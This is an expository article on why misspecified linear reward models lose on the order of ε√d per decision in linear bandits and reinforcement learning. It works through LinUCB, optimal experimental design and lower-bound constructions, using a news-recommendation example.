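# How optimistic learning amplifies approximation error in linear bandits and reinforcement learning

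## Linear models of reward and learning by optimism

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one action from a set, receives a noisy reward for that action only, and tries to collect as much reward as possible over many rounds. Reinforcement learning is the wider problem in which each action also changes the situation the learner faces next. When there are too many actions to try them all, the usual approach is to describe each action by d numbers, its features, and to assume that the expected reward is a linear function of them. This assumption is seldom exactly true. Even if the best linear function is within ε of the true expected reward for every action, the learner's loss per decision is often much more than a few times ε, for two separate reasons.

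One reason is that, for some sets of features, any algorithm must lose on the order of ε√d per decision unless it takes an enormous number of samples. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, constructed the hard examples behind this limit. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, extended the argument to bandits and gave a method that roughly attains ε√d.

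The other reason is optimism, a popular way of exploring that chooses the action whose value could plausibly be highest given the data so far. LinUCB is the standard optimistic algorithm for linear bandits. Lattimore and colleagues also show that unmodified LinUCB can keep losing a fixed amount per decision, however small ε is, on a problem where a corrected version keeps the loss per decision near ε√d. A better algorithm can therefore fix this failure, but no algorithm can get below order ε√d in the worst case without extra structure in the features or the rewards.

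### Choosing among many items

A news site must choose which of k articles to put at the top of its front page, and each article is an action. The reward is 1 if the reader clicks and 0 otherwise, so an article's expected reward is its click-through rate. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, modeled Yahoo!'s front page this way and introduced the name LinUCB. On more than 33 million recorded events, their algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that did not use information about the reader.

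Write μ(a) for the expected reward of article a, and a* for the article with the highest μ. In the stochastic bandit, μ stays fixed, and in round t the learner picks a_t and observes μ(a_t) plus random noise. Its regret over n rounds is the total expected reward lost against always taking the best action:

R_n = E[ Σ_t ( μ(a*) − μ(a_t) ) ].

If regret grows more slowly than n, the average loss per round goes to zero. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context before each choice, here a description of the reader who has just arrived. The best article may differ from reader to reader, so regret compares the learner's choices with the best choice for each reader.

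A learner that treats the articles as unrelated has k separate averages to estimate. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives a regret bound for this approach of order √(kn), up to logarithms, which is useless until n exceeds k. With a million articles, that takes a million readers. To do better, the learner can use a feature map φ, a known rule that turns each article, or each pair of reader and article, into a vector of d numbers describing, for example, topic, length, age, and match with the reader's past interests. Foster and Rakhlin mention two common sources of features, expert knowledge of the domain and the last hidden layer of a pretrained neural network. The linear model assumes that μ(a) = ⟨θ, φ(a)⟩ for some unknown vector θ of d weights, where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate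 and adding the products. The learner then has d weights to estimate instead of k averages, and every click on a sports story gives it information about all the other sports stories.

Nothing about readers guarantees that click rates are linear in anybody's list of features. The approximation error measures how far off the model is at its worst:

ε = min over θ of max over a of | μ(a) − ⟨θ, φ(a)⟩ |.

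A problem is realizable if ε is zero. Otherwise the model is misspecified.

Model error is measured here by its maximum over all actions, whereas an average is enough in ordinary supervised learning, because the predictor meets new cases from the same distribution as its training data. Lattimore and colleagues point out that least squares then has an expected squared error of order d/n + ε², in which no power of d multiplies the model error. The news site, however, shows whichever article has the highest prediction. A model with a very low average error can still badly overrate one article in a million, and that article then goes to the top of the page. Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, similarly note that bandits and reinforcement learning need control of the error at each point, while supervised learning often succeeds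 with control of the average.

### LinUCB when the model is right

Suppose for now that ε is zero. LinUCB repeats four operations, and the first is an estimate. Let x_1, …, x_t be the feature vectors of the articles shown so far and Y_1, …, Y_t the rewards. The algorithm computes

G_t = I + Σ_s x_s x_sᵀ  and  θ̂_t = G_t⁻¹ Σ_s x_s Y_s.

The vector θ̂_t is the regularised least-squares fit, the weights that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors plus a small penalty on large weights. The d-by-d matrix G_t is large in directions of feature space that the learner has sampled often and small in directions it has rarely sampled.

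Next comes a confidence ellipsoid, a region around θ̂_t that contains the true θ with high probability:

(θ̂_t − θ)ᵀ G_t (θ̂_t − θ) ≤ β_t².

The region is narrow where G_t is large and wide where it is small. Proving that such a region is valid is harder than it looks, because the learner's later choices depend on the noise in its earlier observations, so the data are not independent. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, list several earlier papers that slipped on this point, the one that introduced LinUCB among them. Their own theorem covers all rounds at once. If features and weights have length at most one, R is the scale of the noise and δ the tolerated probability of failure, it allows

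β_t = R √( d log((1 + t)/δ) ) + 1.

From the ellipsoid the algorithm derives an exploration bonus. The highest value that any weight vector in the ellipsoid assigns to article a works out to

⟨θ̂_t, φ(a)⟩ + β_t √( φ(a)ᵀ G_t⁻¹ φ(a) ),

which is the estimate plus an amount for uncertainty. LinUCB then chooses the article with the largest sum. The closely related algorithm OFUL, from the same paper by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, picks an article and a weight vector from the ellipsoid jointly so as to maximise the predicted reward, and that comes to the same rule. (In its simplest form, the LinUCB of Li and colleagues fitted a separate weight vector to each article. The theory below concerns the version with one weight vector that all articles share.)

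Suppose the site has shown a pure sports story, with features (1, 0), 99 times but has never shown a pure politics story, with features (0, 1). Then G_t has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The square root in the bonus is 0.1 for the sports story and 1 for the politics story, so the politics story gets ten times the bonus. For a third article with features (0.8, 0.6), also never shown, the square root is about 0.61. This is lower than for the politics story because the site already has data on the article's sports component.

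The regret bound follows in a few lines. As long as θ lies in the ellipsoid, the optimistic value of the chosen article is at least that of the best article, which is at least the best article's true value. The chosen article's true value, for its part, cannot fall short of its own optimistic value by more than twice its bonus. So the loss in any round is at most twice the bonus of the article shown. Adding up over n rounds with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

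R_n ≤ 2 β_n √( n Σ_t x_tᵀ G_{t−1}⁻¹ x_t ).

The elliptic potential lemma, as Foster and Rakhlin call it, bounds the sum under the root by 2d log(1 + n/d). Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove a version of it in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) and trace the idea back to at least 1979. Since β_n is of order √(d log n), the regret is of order d√n, up to logarithmic factors.

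The number of articles k appears nowhere in that bound. The ellipsoid limits the error in every direction of feature space at once, so the proof needs no separate guarantee for each article. And whenever the site shows an article about which it is unsure, G_t grows in that article's direction, which shrinks the bonus of every other article pointing roughly the same way. There are only d independent directions in which to be unsure. Large uncertainties therefore run out at a rate that d governs, whether the menu holds a hundred articles or a billion. With d = 20 and a million articles, and logarithms aside, regret falls from about 1000√n to about 20√n. (Computation is another matter, since the algorithm still has to score every article on the menu.)

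This is close to the best possible. Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008) wanted bounds that stay useful when the number of actions is exponential in d or infinite, and in *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback* they proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds. For a finite set of k actions, Chu, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, proved a regret bound of order √(dn) that depends on k only logarithmically, and a lower bound that matches it except for logarithmic factors.

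All of this depends on the true θ lying in the ellipsoid. When ε is above zero, a true θ may not exist, and the optimistic estimate of the best article's value may be below its real value.

### Decisions in sequence

The first article a reader sees may affect whether they stay on the site to see another. A contextual bandit cannot model this effect because it takes the sequence of contexts as given. If the learner's choices affect what comes next, the right model is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a reward and a probability distribution over the next state. A policy π is a rule for picking an action in every state.

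The action-value function Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. In an episodic problem, the total runs to the end of an episode of H steps, where H is the horizon. If there is no fixed end, a discount factor γ below one keeps the total finite. A reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, so the effective length of the problem is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Q* is the action-value function of the best policy. Taking the action with the largest Q* in each state is optimal, so an agent that knows Q* doesn't need to plan ahead. With H = 1 and a single state, the problem reduces to a bandit and Q* equals μ.

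Features now describe state-action pairs, and ε is the largest gap over all pairs between the action-value function and its best linear approximation in the features. Some results require ε to be small only for Q*, while others require this for the action-value function of every policy, which is a much stronger assumption.

How the learner gets its data also matters. In the ordinary setting, it can only act from the state its last action led to. A generative model is a simulator that returns a sample reward and next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Du and colleagues consider an even easier setting, in which the learner knows all the transition probabilities but not the rewards.

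### The price of model error without any learning

How much should a model error of ε cost? Imagine someone who need not learn at all, because they already know the weight vector θ* that attains the minimum in the definition of ε. They show the article â with the highest linear prediction. Its true value is at least its prediction minus ε. Its prediction is at least that of the truly best article a*, which in turn is at least μ(a*) minus ε. Together,

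μ(â) ≥ ⟨θ*, φ(â)⟩ − ε ≥ ⟨θ*, φ(a*)⟩ − ε ≥ μ(a*) − 2ε.

So the informed chooser loses at most 2ε per decision, whatever d and k are. This bound is tight. For example, if two articles have identical features but click rates of 6% and 4%, the best linear fit predicts 5% for both, so ε is one percentage point. If the chooser breaks the tie in favor of the worse article, it loses two percentage points, or 2ε.

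Lattimore and colleagues use the same step in a more general form. If a learner's estimates are within some tolerance of the truth on every action, choosing the action with the highest estimate loses at most twice that tolerance. In a discounted decision process, the mistake can recur at each step. They quote a 1994 result that acting greedily on an estimate of Q* with error at most ε loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

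Older work on approximate dynamic programming, which computes policies from approximate value functions, studied the same kind of question. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) bounds the eventual loss of approximate policy iteration, a method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, by 2γ/(1 − γ)² times an accumulated approximation error. At γ = 0.9 that multiplier is 180. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) gives a finer bound with the same factor, which replaces the maximum error with a weighted average but adds another constant that depends on the problem. Both bounds take the size of the errors as given and follow them through the iterations, so neither includes the number of samples. Du and colleagues remark that the literature had left the statistical side largely unexplored.

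A real learner must extrapolate to untried actions from noisy rewards for the actions it has chosen, without knowing θ* or having value estimates of guaranteed accuracy. The expected reward of each action may differ from the best linear function by up to ε. The learner's regret typically has one part that grows like √n, which comes from having to learn, and another proportional to εn, which more data cannot remove under the same method. The amplification factor is the loss per decision due to model error, divided by ε. It is at most 2 for the informed chooser, and the question is how far above 2 it must be for a learner that must estimate the weights from data.

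## How least squares enlarges a small model error

A learner estimates the weights from rewards that contain the model error, and extrapolation can enlarge that error even without noise. Suppose for now that querying an action returns its exact expected reward.

Let the news site have d = 100 features, one per topic, and let the learner query 100 articles that are each purely about one topic. Their feature vectors are the coordinate vectors (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on. Some weight vector θ predicts click rates to within ε = 0.01, or one percentage point, but all 100 of these articles happen to do better than θ predicts by exactly ε. With 100 answers and 100 weights, least squares fits the answers perfectly, so every estimated weight is too high by ε. Now predict the click rate of an article that touches on every topic equally, with features (1, …, 1)/√d, which also has length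 one. The prediction exceeds that of θ by

d · ε · (1/√d) = ε√d,

which is 0.1. The answers were all within one percentage point of the linear model, and the prediction is ten percentage points above it.

This happens because the 100 errors have the same sign and the mixed article adds them up. If their signs were random, the errors would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be about ε. But whatever the signs are, some feature vector with entries ±1/√d matches them, and a long menu may well contain an article close to that vector. The learner tends to pick such an article because it looks for the highest prediction.

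An overestimate costs nothing unless it changes the choice. To see how much it can cost, call the mixed vector u and put both u and −u on the menu with the 100 coordinate vectors. Let every weight in θ be −0.0099. Each coordinate action has a true reward of 0.0001, which is 0.01 above its linear value. Let the true rewards of u and −u be −0.109 and 0.109, each 0.01 further from zero than its linear value. No other linear function fits these 102 rewards better, so ε is exactly 0.01. From 100 answers of 0.0001, least squares predicts 0.001 for u and −0.001 for −u. The learner picks u and loses 0.218, almost 22 times ε. (With only 102 actions it could have queried the last two as well. The lower bound that holds for every algorithm needs a menu far too long for that.)

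### Where the √d comes from

Lattimore and colleagues bound this effect for any features and any choice of queries. Write the expected reward as μ(a) = ⟨θ, φ(a)⟩ + Δ(a), where |Δ(a)| ≤ ε for every action. A design ρ is a probability distribution over actions. The learner queries every action with ρ(a) above zero and gives its answer weight ρ(a) in a least-squares fit:

G = Σ_a ρ(a) φ(a) φ(a)ᵀ  and  θ̂ = G⁻¹ Σ_a ρ(a) μ(a) φ(a).

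This G is an averaged version of LinUCB's matrix G_t, without the penalty on large weights. If we substitute the expression for μ(a), the linear part gives back θ exactly, and what remains is the bias:

θ̂ − θ = G⁻¹ Σ_a ρ(a) Δ(a) φ(a).

For any action b, queried or not, the prediction therefore differs from the linear value ⟨θ, φ(b)⟩ by

Σ_a ρ(a) Δ(a) w(a),  where w(a) = φ(b)ᵀ G⁻¹ φ(a).

The number w(a) is the pull that the answer for a has on the prediction for b. Two inequalities finish the derivation. The first is Hölder's, which here only means that the sum is largest when every Δ(a) has size ε and the same sign as w(a). The second is Jensen's, by which the average of |w(a)| is at most the square root of the average of w(a)²:

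|Σ_a ρ(a) Δ(a) w(a)| ≤ ε Σ_a ρ(a) |w(a)| ≤ ε √( Σ_a ρ(a) w(a)² ) = ε √( φ(b)ᵀ G⁻¹ φ(b) ).

The quantity under the last root is the leverage of b. Apart from scaling and the penalty, the same quantity appears under the root in LinUCB's exploration bonus. Statisticians care about leverage because it determines how much noise affects a prediction. If the learner takes n samples in the proportions of ρ, with noise of variance one, then the variance of the prediction for b is b's leverage divided by n. Leverage therefore limits both the error from noise and the error from the model, but only the noise variance is divided by n.

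In the example with 100 topics, ρ puts 1/d on each coordinate vector, so G is the identity matrix divided by d. For the mixed article, every w(a) equals √d, and both inequalities hold with equality. With other features, Jensen's step can make the bound much looser. The online lecture notes RL Theory give the example of state aggregation, where the features record only which of d groups an action belongs to. With one query per group, the prediction for b depends only on the answer from its own group, and the average of |w(a)| is 1. The leverage is still d, so the bound is too large by a factor of √d.

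### Choosing what to query

The bound depends on the design only through the worst-case leverage g(ρ), which is the largest leverage of any action. No design can bring g(ρ) below d, because the average leverage, weighted by ρ, is the trace of G⁻¹G, which equals d, and a maximum cannot be smaller than an average. Under the coordinate design, an action's leverage is d times its squared length, so it is at most d when no feature vector is longer than one. The 100 queries were therefore already an optimal design by this criterion, and the estimate for the mixed article was still off by ε√d.

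Not every set of features contains convenient coordinate vectors. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that a design with g(ρ) = d exists anyway, for any finite set of actions whose feature vectors span all d dimensions. Their theorem states that three properties of a design are equivalent:

- it minimises the worst-case leverage g(ρ);
- it maximises the determinant of G;
- its worst-case leverage is exactly d.

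They also showed that some optimal design needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different actions.

Why should a determinant have anything to do with the worst case? Krieg, Pozharska and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling projections in the uniform norm*, give a self-contained proof whose main step is short. Take a design that maximises det G, and move a small share α of its weight to some action b. The matrix becomes (1 − α)G + αφ(b)φ(b)ᵀ, and its determinant starts to change at the rate

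det G · ( φ(b)ᵀ G⁻¹ φ(b) − d ).

At a maximum this rate cannot be positive, because otherwise the learner could increase the determinant by querying b more often. The leverage of b is therefore at most d.

The theorem has a geometric meaning. The points x with xᵀG⁻¹x ≤ d form an ellipsoid centred at the origin. For an optimal design, this ellipsoid contains the feature vectors of all actions, and it is the smallest such ellipsoid by volume. The actions to query, which Lattimore and colleagues call the core set, lie on its surface. In the example, the ellipsoid is the unit ball, and the only feature vectors on its surface are the coordinate vectors and that of the mixed article, which the design leaves out.

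The factor √d can also be explained geometrically, by comparing the ball with the region whose corners are the coordinate vectors and their negatives. This region is a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. For any point inside it, the absolute values of the features sum to at most one, so errors of size ε in the answers add up to at most ε in the prediction. The mixed article's features sum to √d, so it lies √d times as far from the origin as the region's surface in that direction. This factor is about 1.4 in two dimensions and 10 in 100 dimensions. The surfaces of the ball and the region meet only at the region's corners, and in high dimensions the ball extends far beyond the region's faces in most directions.

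Poorly chosen queries can enlarge the error much more, even in low dimension. Suppose d = 2 and the learner queries two very similar articles, with features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). If the first answer is too high by ε and the second too low by ε, the second estimated weight is too low by 20ε. The prediction for an article with features (0, 1) is then also off by 20ε, whereas a factor of √d would limit the error to about 1.4ε. RL Theory's *Approximate Policy Iteration* warns more generally that the extrapolation error is uncontrolled unless the learner chooses its query points carefully.

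### A good action from a few hundred queries

An exact optimal design may use up to d(d + 1)/2 actions, or 5,050 when d = 100. Lattimore and colleagues save most of these queries by accepting a slightly worse design. A lemma in Todd's 2016 book on minimum-volume ellipsoids provides one with worst-case leverage at most 2d and a core set of at most

4d log log d + 16

actions, together with an algorithm that finds it in roughly kd² steps for a menu of k actions. The learner queries each action in the core set once, fits θ̂ with the design's weights, and picks the action with the highest prediction.

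Every prediction is then within ε√(2d) of the linear function θ, which is itself within ε of the truth. The total error is at most ε(1 + √(2d)) on every action at once. Choosing the highest prediction loses at most twice that, by the same step that gave the informed chooser's 2ε, so the chosen action is within

2ε(1 + √(2d))

of the best. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that comes to about 627 queries and a loss of at most 0.30. The exact design would lower the second number to 2ε(1 + √d) = 0.22, for up to 5,050 queries. The example with u and −u, where the loss was 0.218, shows that this version of the bound is almost tight for least squares.

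The number of actions k has no effect on either figure. A site with a million articles still needs only 627 queries, although it must process all million feature vectors to compute the design. A guarantee of 0.30 is useless when click rates are a few percent. If ε were 0.0001, the same 627 queries would guarantee a loss of at most 0.003, which might be good enough. The features therefore help only when ε is small compared with 1/√d times the reward differences that matter.

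The method also works with inexact answers. If each answer is off by up to a further β, the prediction error is at most ε + (ε + β)√(2d), so the factor √(2d) applies to errors in the answers as well as errors in the model. This matters in reinforcement learning, where the answers are estimates from simulated runs.

Later work on the same problem in approximation theory reduced the number of queries. Krieg and colleagues proved that 2d well-chosen points suffice for an unweighted least-squares fit whose error is at most 60√d times that of the best linear function. They also showed that with a number of points proportional to d, no method that is linear in the answers can improve on the order √d in general, and they cite an older result that with exactly d points the factor may have to grow like d. At d = 100, their bound guarantees a factor of 600 with 200 queries, against about 15 for the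 627 queries of Lattimore and colleagues. The new bound therefore improves how the number of queries grows with d, but it does not help a practitioner with 100 features.

Replacing least squares with a fit that limits the largest error does not by itself give a much better guarantee. A learner could choose weights that match every answer to within ε. Such weights exist because θ is one example. The predictions from these weights and from θ then differ by at most 2ε on the queried actions. How far they can differ elsewhere depends on how much larger a linear function can be on the whole menu than on the queried actions. *A Survey of Sampling Discretization of Integral and Uniform Norms* (Dai, Kosov and Temlyakov, 2026) collects the known bounds on this ratio. With a number of points proportional to d, the ratio can be brought close to √d for any features, so the new fit has roughly the same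 guarantee as least squares. Reducing the ratio to 2 takes at most 9^d points, a number with 96 digits when d = 100. The learner's predictions would then be within 5ε of the truth, and its loss would be at most 10ε, with no factor of d. The survey also gives a family of functions for which any constant ratio requires exponentially many points.

### Why ordinary prediction escapes

Supervised learning avoids the factor √d when the test cases come from the same distribution as the training data. With unlimited data, least squares finds the linear function with the smallest average squared error on that distribution. The linear function given by θ has error at most ε everywhere, so its average squared error is at most ε², and the least-squares solution does no worse. With only n training cases, estimating the d weights adds a term of order d/n to the average squared error.

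None of this limits the error on a particular case. Suppose that 99.9% of the training data consists of the pure articles from the example, in equal shares, and 0.1% is the mixed article. Suppose also that each pure article does better than θ predicts by ε, and the mixed article does worse by ε. Given infinitely many observations, least squares raises each weight by about 0.90ε. It then predicts the pure articles to within 0.10ε but overestimates the mixed article by 10ε. Its root-mean-square error over the whole distribution is 0.33ε, about a third of θ's. The fit is therefore better than θ for predicting clicks on articles drawn from this distribution, but a news site that shows whichever article has the highest prediction may end up showing the mixed article to everyone.

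The site's choice has changed the distribution, so an article that made up one case in a thousand is now every case. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, study such shifts for general classes of predictors, including linear ones. Let C be the largest ratio between a case's probability at test time and its probability in training, which is 1,000 for the mixed article. They prove that the squared error of least squares after the shift can come arbitrarily close to Cε², even with infinite data and even though the class contains a predictor with error at most ε everywhere. Their proof uses two predictors with practically the same average error in training. One is off by ε everywhere. The other is badly wrong in a small region that contains all the test cases, and exactly right elsewhere.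 Least squares can choose the second predictor because it compares only average training error, which does not depend on where the errors are.

### More data of the same kind

Now put the noise back. In their analysis of phased elimination, an algorithm that samples in rounds and drops actions that look poor, Lattimore and colleagues split the error of a prediction into two parts. With about m samples spread according to a near-optimal design, and noise of scale one, the prediction for a given action differs from its linear value by at most

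2ε√d + √( (4d/m) log(1/α) )

with probability at least 1 − 2α. Take d = 100, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.001. The noise term is 0.53 after 10,000 samples and 0.053 after a million. The model term is 0.2 in both cases. Repeating a query averages out the noise in its answer, but the model error in the answer is the same every time. The formula for the bias contains the proportions in which the learner samples the actions and does not contain the number of samples at all.

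Maran and Szepesvári show in *Beyond Least Squares* (2025) that least squares can enlarge a small model error even in the limit of infinite data, where overfitting is impossible. In that limit, the fit is the projection of the true reward function onto the linear functions. This projection can enlarge the error by a factor, called the Lebesgue constant in approximation theory, that depends on the features and the sampling distribution. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights, does not solve the problem. A small penalty leaves the factor nearly unchanged, and a large one distorts the fit even when the linear model is exactly right. According to *Beyond Least Squares*, cross-validation and early stopping do not solve it either, because they are designed to achieve a low average error on test data, which least squares already does in the limit.

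Amortila and colleagues propose a regression method that can do better under distribution shift. It compares each candidate predictor with every other, using only the cases where the two disagree by more than a few ε. A candidate then can't make up for large errors in one region by being slightly more accurate everywhere else. With enough data, the squared error after the shift is of order ε², whatever the ratio C, but the amount of data needed still grows in proportion to C. A learner that samples k actions uniformly and may then choose any one of them has C = k, so it needs at least on the order of k samples, as many as it would take to try every action.

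## Why every algorithm faces a loss of order ε√d

Least squares can turn a model error of ε into a prediction error of ε√d. For some features, neither using another estimator nor choosing each query based on earlier answers helps. Up to a logarithmic factor, any learner must try a large share of the actions to lose much less than ε√d, even if the answers contain no noise. The proof combines a search problem that has no shortcut with a fact about high-dimensional vectors.

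### One paying article among k

Suppose that exactly one of k articles attracts any clicks. Its expected reward is 1, every other article's is 0, and a query returns the exact value. Until the learner hits the paying article, all the answers are 0, and each of them only rules out the article just tried. If the paying article is equally likely to be any of the k, it is equally likely to come at any place in the order that the learner follows. The average number of queries is then

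(1 + 2 + … + k)/k = (k + 1)/2.

Randomising the choices does not lower this number. A randomised algorithm is a mixture of deterministic ones, each of which follows a fixed order until it sees a reward, and every order without repeats gives the same average. So for any algorithm, there is some position of the rewarding article that takes at least (k + 1)/2 queries on average to find. A learner that knows one article gives a reward could skip the last query, but this saves only 1/k of a query on average. Allowing occasional failure doesn't help much either. Du and colleagues prove that a learner that must find the article with probability 0.9 needs at least 0.9k queries in the worst case.

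### Features that fit every possible winner

Each article now has d features. In d dimensions, at most d nonzero vectors can be exactly at right angles to one another. If we allow small deviations from a right angle, the number of vectors can grow exponentially with d.

One way to find such vectors is to set every feature of every article to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin toss, which gives each feature vector length one. The inner product of two such vectors is the average of d random signs, which is typically about 1/√d in size. The University of Washington lecture notes *Curse of Dimensionality, Dimension Reduction* use Hoeffding's inequality to show that much larger values are exponentially unlikely. For any one pair of articles, the inner product exceeds ε in absolute value with probability at most 2exp(−dε²/2). If d is at least 8 log(k)/ε², with natural logarithms here and below, this is at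 most 2/k⁴. There are fewer than k²/2 pairs, so the probability that any of them exceeds ε is below 1/k². Suitable vectors therefore exist, and nearly every set of tosses produces them.

Lattimore and colleagues derive the same fact from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about placing points in fewer dimensions while nearly preserving their distances. Whenever d ≥ 8 log(k)/ε², there are k vectors of length one in d dimensions with

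|⟨φ(a), φ(b)⟩| ≤ ε for all a ≠ b.

For a million articles and ε = 0.1, about 11,000 features are enough.

With these features, the reward is nearly linear, whichever article pays. Call the paying article i and use its own feature vector as the weight vector, θ = φ(i). Then:

- for article i, the prediction is ⟨φ(i), φ(i)⟩ = 1, which is exactly its reward;
- for any other article a, the prediction is ⟨φ(i), φ(a)⟩, which lies between −ε and ε, while the reward is 0.

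The largest error is therefore at most ε. The same table of features works for every i, so reading it does not help the learner guess the correct i. A learner without features could generate such a table itself by tossing coins, so the table cannot reduce the number of queries below the (k + 1)/2 needed without it.

Until the learner finds the rewarding article, its best choice may be worth 1 less than the optimum, although the model error is only ε. At the smallest ε that the lemma allows, this loss is 1/ε = √(d/(8 log k)) times the model error. This factor is the source of the √d in the lower bound, and of a logarithm that the upper bound from optimal design does not have.

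### How many queries a smaller loss costs

We can rescale the example to see what a learner must pay for a given accuracy. Let the one good article pay δ instead of 1, use features whose inner products are at most ε/δ, and set θ = δφ(i). The model error is still at most ε, and a learner that guarantees a loss below δ must find the good article. The menu can now be as long as the lemma permits, which is exponential in d. Lattimore and colleagues conclude that for every δ above ε there are features for which the learner needs at least

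½ exp( ((d − 1)/8) · (ε/δ)² )

queries. When d = 801, the fraction (d − 1)/8 is 100, and the formula gives these values:

| Loss that the learner must stay below | Smallest possible number of queries |
|---|---|
| 2ε | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3ε | 33,000 |
| 4ε | 259 |
| 5ε | 27 |
| ε√d, about 28ε | 0.6 |

An algorithm that already knows the best weights loses at most 2ε. A learner may need 36 billion queries to do as well. The lower bound on queries becomes trivial at δ = ε√d, as it must, because a near-optimal design guarantees a loss of order ε√d with about 6,100 queries.

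The numbers in the rows for 4ε and 5ε are already too small to be evidence about model error. Even when 801 articles are at exact right angles and the linear model is perfect, finding the one with the reward takes 401 queries on average. At d = 801, the construction therefore proves only that an amplification factor of about 3.9 is unavoidable, while the near-optimal design guarantees a factor of at most 82. The best possible factor for the worst features lies somewhere between these numbers. The order ε√d describes how the loss grows with d, but gives little information about its size for a model with a few hundred features.

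The growth is easier to see with a menu of fixed length. In *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020), the same argument appears in the form that at least (k + 1)/2 queries are necessary for any tolerance up to

ε √( (d − 1)/(8 log k) ).

For a million articles, this threshold is 2.7ε when d = 801 and 30ε when d = 100,001. To guarantee a smaller loss, the learner must query half a million articles on average. RL Theory's *Limits of query-efficient planning* gives a bound of the same exponential form for planning with a simulator when there are many actions, but its constant is 1/32 instead of about 1/8.

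The bound holds however the learner processes its data, even if it knows ε, knows that exactly one article gives a reward, or has unlimited computing power. It also holds for learners that don't use optimism, so a better exploration rule cannot remove the loss.

### The same limit for regret

A news site can't search first and start earning later, because every query is also an article that a reader sees. If the good article pays ε√((d − 1)/(8 log k)) and the others nothing, the site loses that amount in every round until it finds the good one. Lattimore and colleagues turned this into a lower bound on regret. *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* (2021) proves it again with a more careful count of the wasted rounds. For some features and any algorithm, there is a reward function within ε of linear such that

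R_n ≥ (ε/4) · min(n, k − 1) · √( (d − 1)/(8 log k) ).

The formula has no √n term because the rewards have no noise. All of the regret comes from the model error, and the regret grows in proportion to n as long as n is below k.

If the number of articles k is much smaller than the number of rounds n, the site can try every article once and show the good one from then on. The bound then stops growing at n = k − 1, and the loss per round tends to zero. If k is instead exponential in d, log k is of order d, and the square root in the bound shrinks to a constant. The bound is strongest when k is comparable to n or larger, but no more than a power of d. In that range the loss per round is of order ε√d apart from logarithms, and Lattimore and colleagues' phased elimination achieves the same order. *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* describes this as the realistic regime, in which there are many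 actions and too few rounds to try them all.

A site with a few dozen articles and a million readers a day is outside the hard case, and it can reasonably treat the articles as unrelated instead of using a linear model with a large error. A shop with millions of products, most of which no given group of customers will ever see, is much closer to the hard case.

### Where learning is easy again

The lower bound is compatible with older work based on the eluder dimension, though the two seemed to conflict. The eluder dimension roughly measures how many actions in a row can each have a reward that a learner can't predict from the rewards of the earlier ones. This number is moderate for linear models, which suggested that a sufficiently accurate linear model makes learning efficient. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, showed that the two results apply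 to different combinations of ε and d.

Their positive result uses an algorithm that samples where plausible models disagree most. It assumes exact answers, rewards between 0 and 1, and features and weights of length at most one. Before each query it does the following:

1. It keeps every weight vector whose squared prediction errors on the t articles tried so far add up to at most ε²t. The best weight vector θ* always survives, since none of its errors exceeds ε.
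2. For each article, it computes the highest and the lowest prediction that any surviving weight vector makes.
3. It queries the article for which these two numbers are furthest apart.

Unlike an optimistic learner, a learner using this rule picks articles only by how uncertain their values are, regardless of how good they might be. Once the largest disagreement falls to w, the learner can stop and choose the article with the highest plausible value, losing at most w + 2ε.

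To bound the number of trials, Van Roy and Dong use a determinant, much as in the analysis of LinUCB. Each query with a disagreement of at least 2ε√t multiplies the determinant of a d-by-d matrix of past features by at least 3/2. Because the feature vectors have length at most one, the determinant cannot grow by more than a factor of (1 + 1/(dε²))^d in total. After at most

3d log(1 + 1/(dε²))

trials, the disagreement must therefore have fallen below 2ε√t. With t of order d, apart from the logarithm, this is again of order ε√d. The weight vectors that survive may spread their total squared error ε²t over all the trials or have most of it in one direction, and the learner has to allow for the second possibility.

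For d = 801 and ε = 0.0003, the formula gives about 22,900 trials and a loss of at most 0.09. The near-optimal design needs only 6,100 queries to guarantee a loss of at most 0.025. Van Roy and Dong's note is more interesting for its comparison of the two regimes than for this formula.

The lemma about nearly orthogonal vectors requires d ≥ 8 log(k)/ε², which is the same as

ε√d ≥ √(8 log k).

For a million articles, the right-hand side is 10.5. Van Roy and Dong's algorithm, in contrast, needs ε√d to be small. If the learner tolerates a loss of 1/4, then ε√d ≤ 1/100 is sufficient, for any number of articles. They chose the figure 1/100 to keep the comparison simple, and for large d their condition actually holds up to about 0.027. (Their note gives the lower bound as order 2^d trials. The lemma only provides features for up to exp(dε²/8) articles, however, so the number of trials that it supports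 is about half of that.)

Neither result covers the values in between. Lattimore and colleagues narrow this region from both ends. Their design reaches a loss of 1/4 as long as ε√d is below about 0.088. If the good article has a reward of just over 1/4 instead of 1, the lower bound applies once ε√d reaches 2.6 instead of 10.5. For 801 features and a million articles, that still leaves every ε between 0.003 and 0.09 uncovered. A model of click rates could easily have an error in this range.

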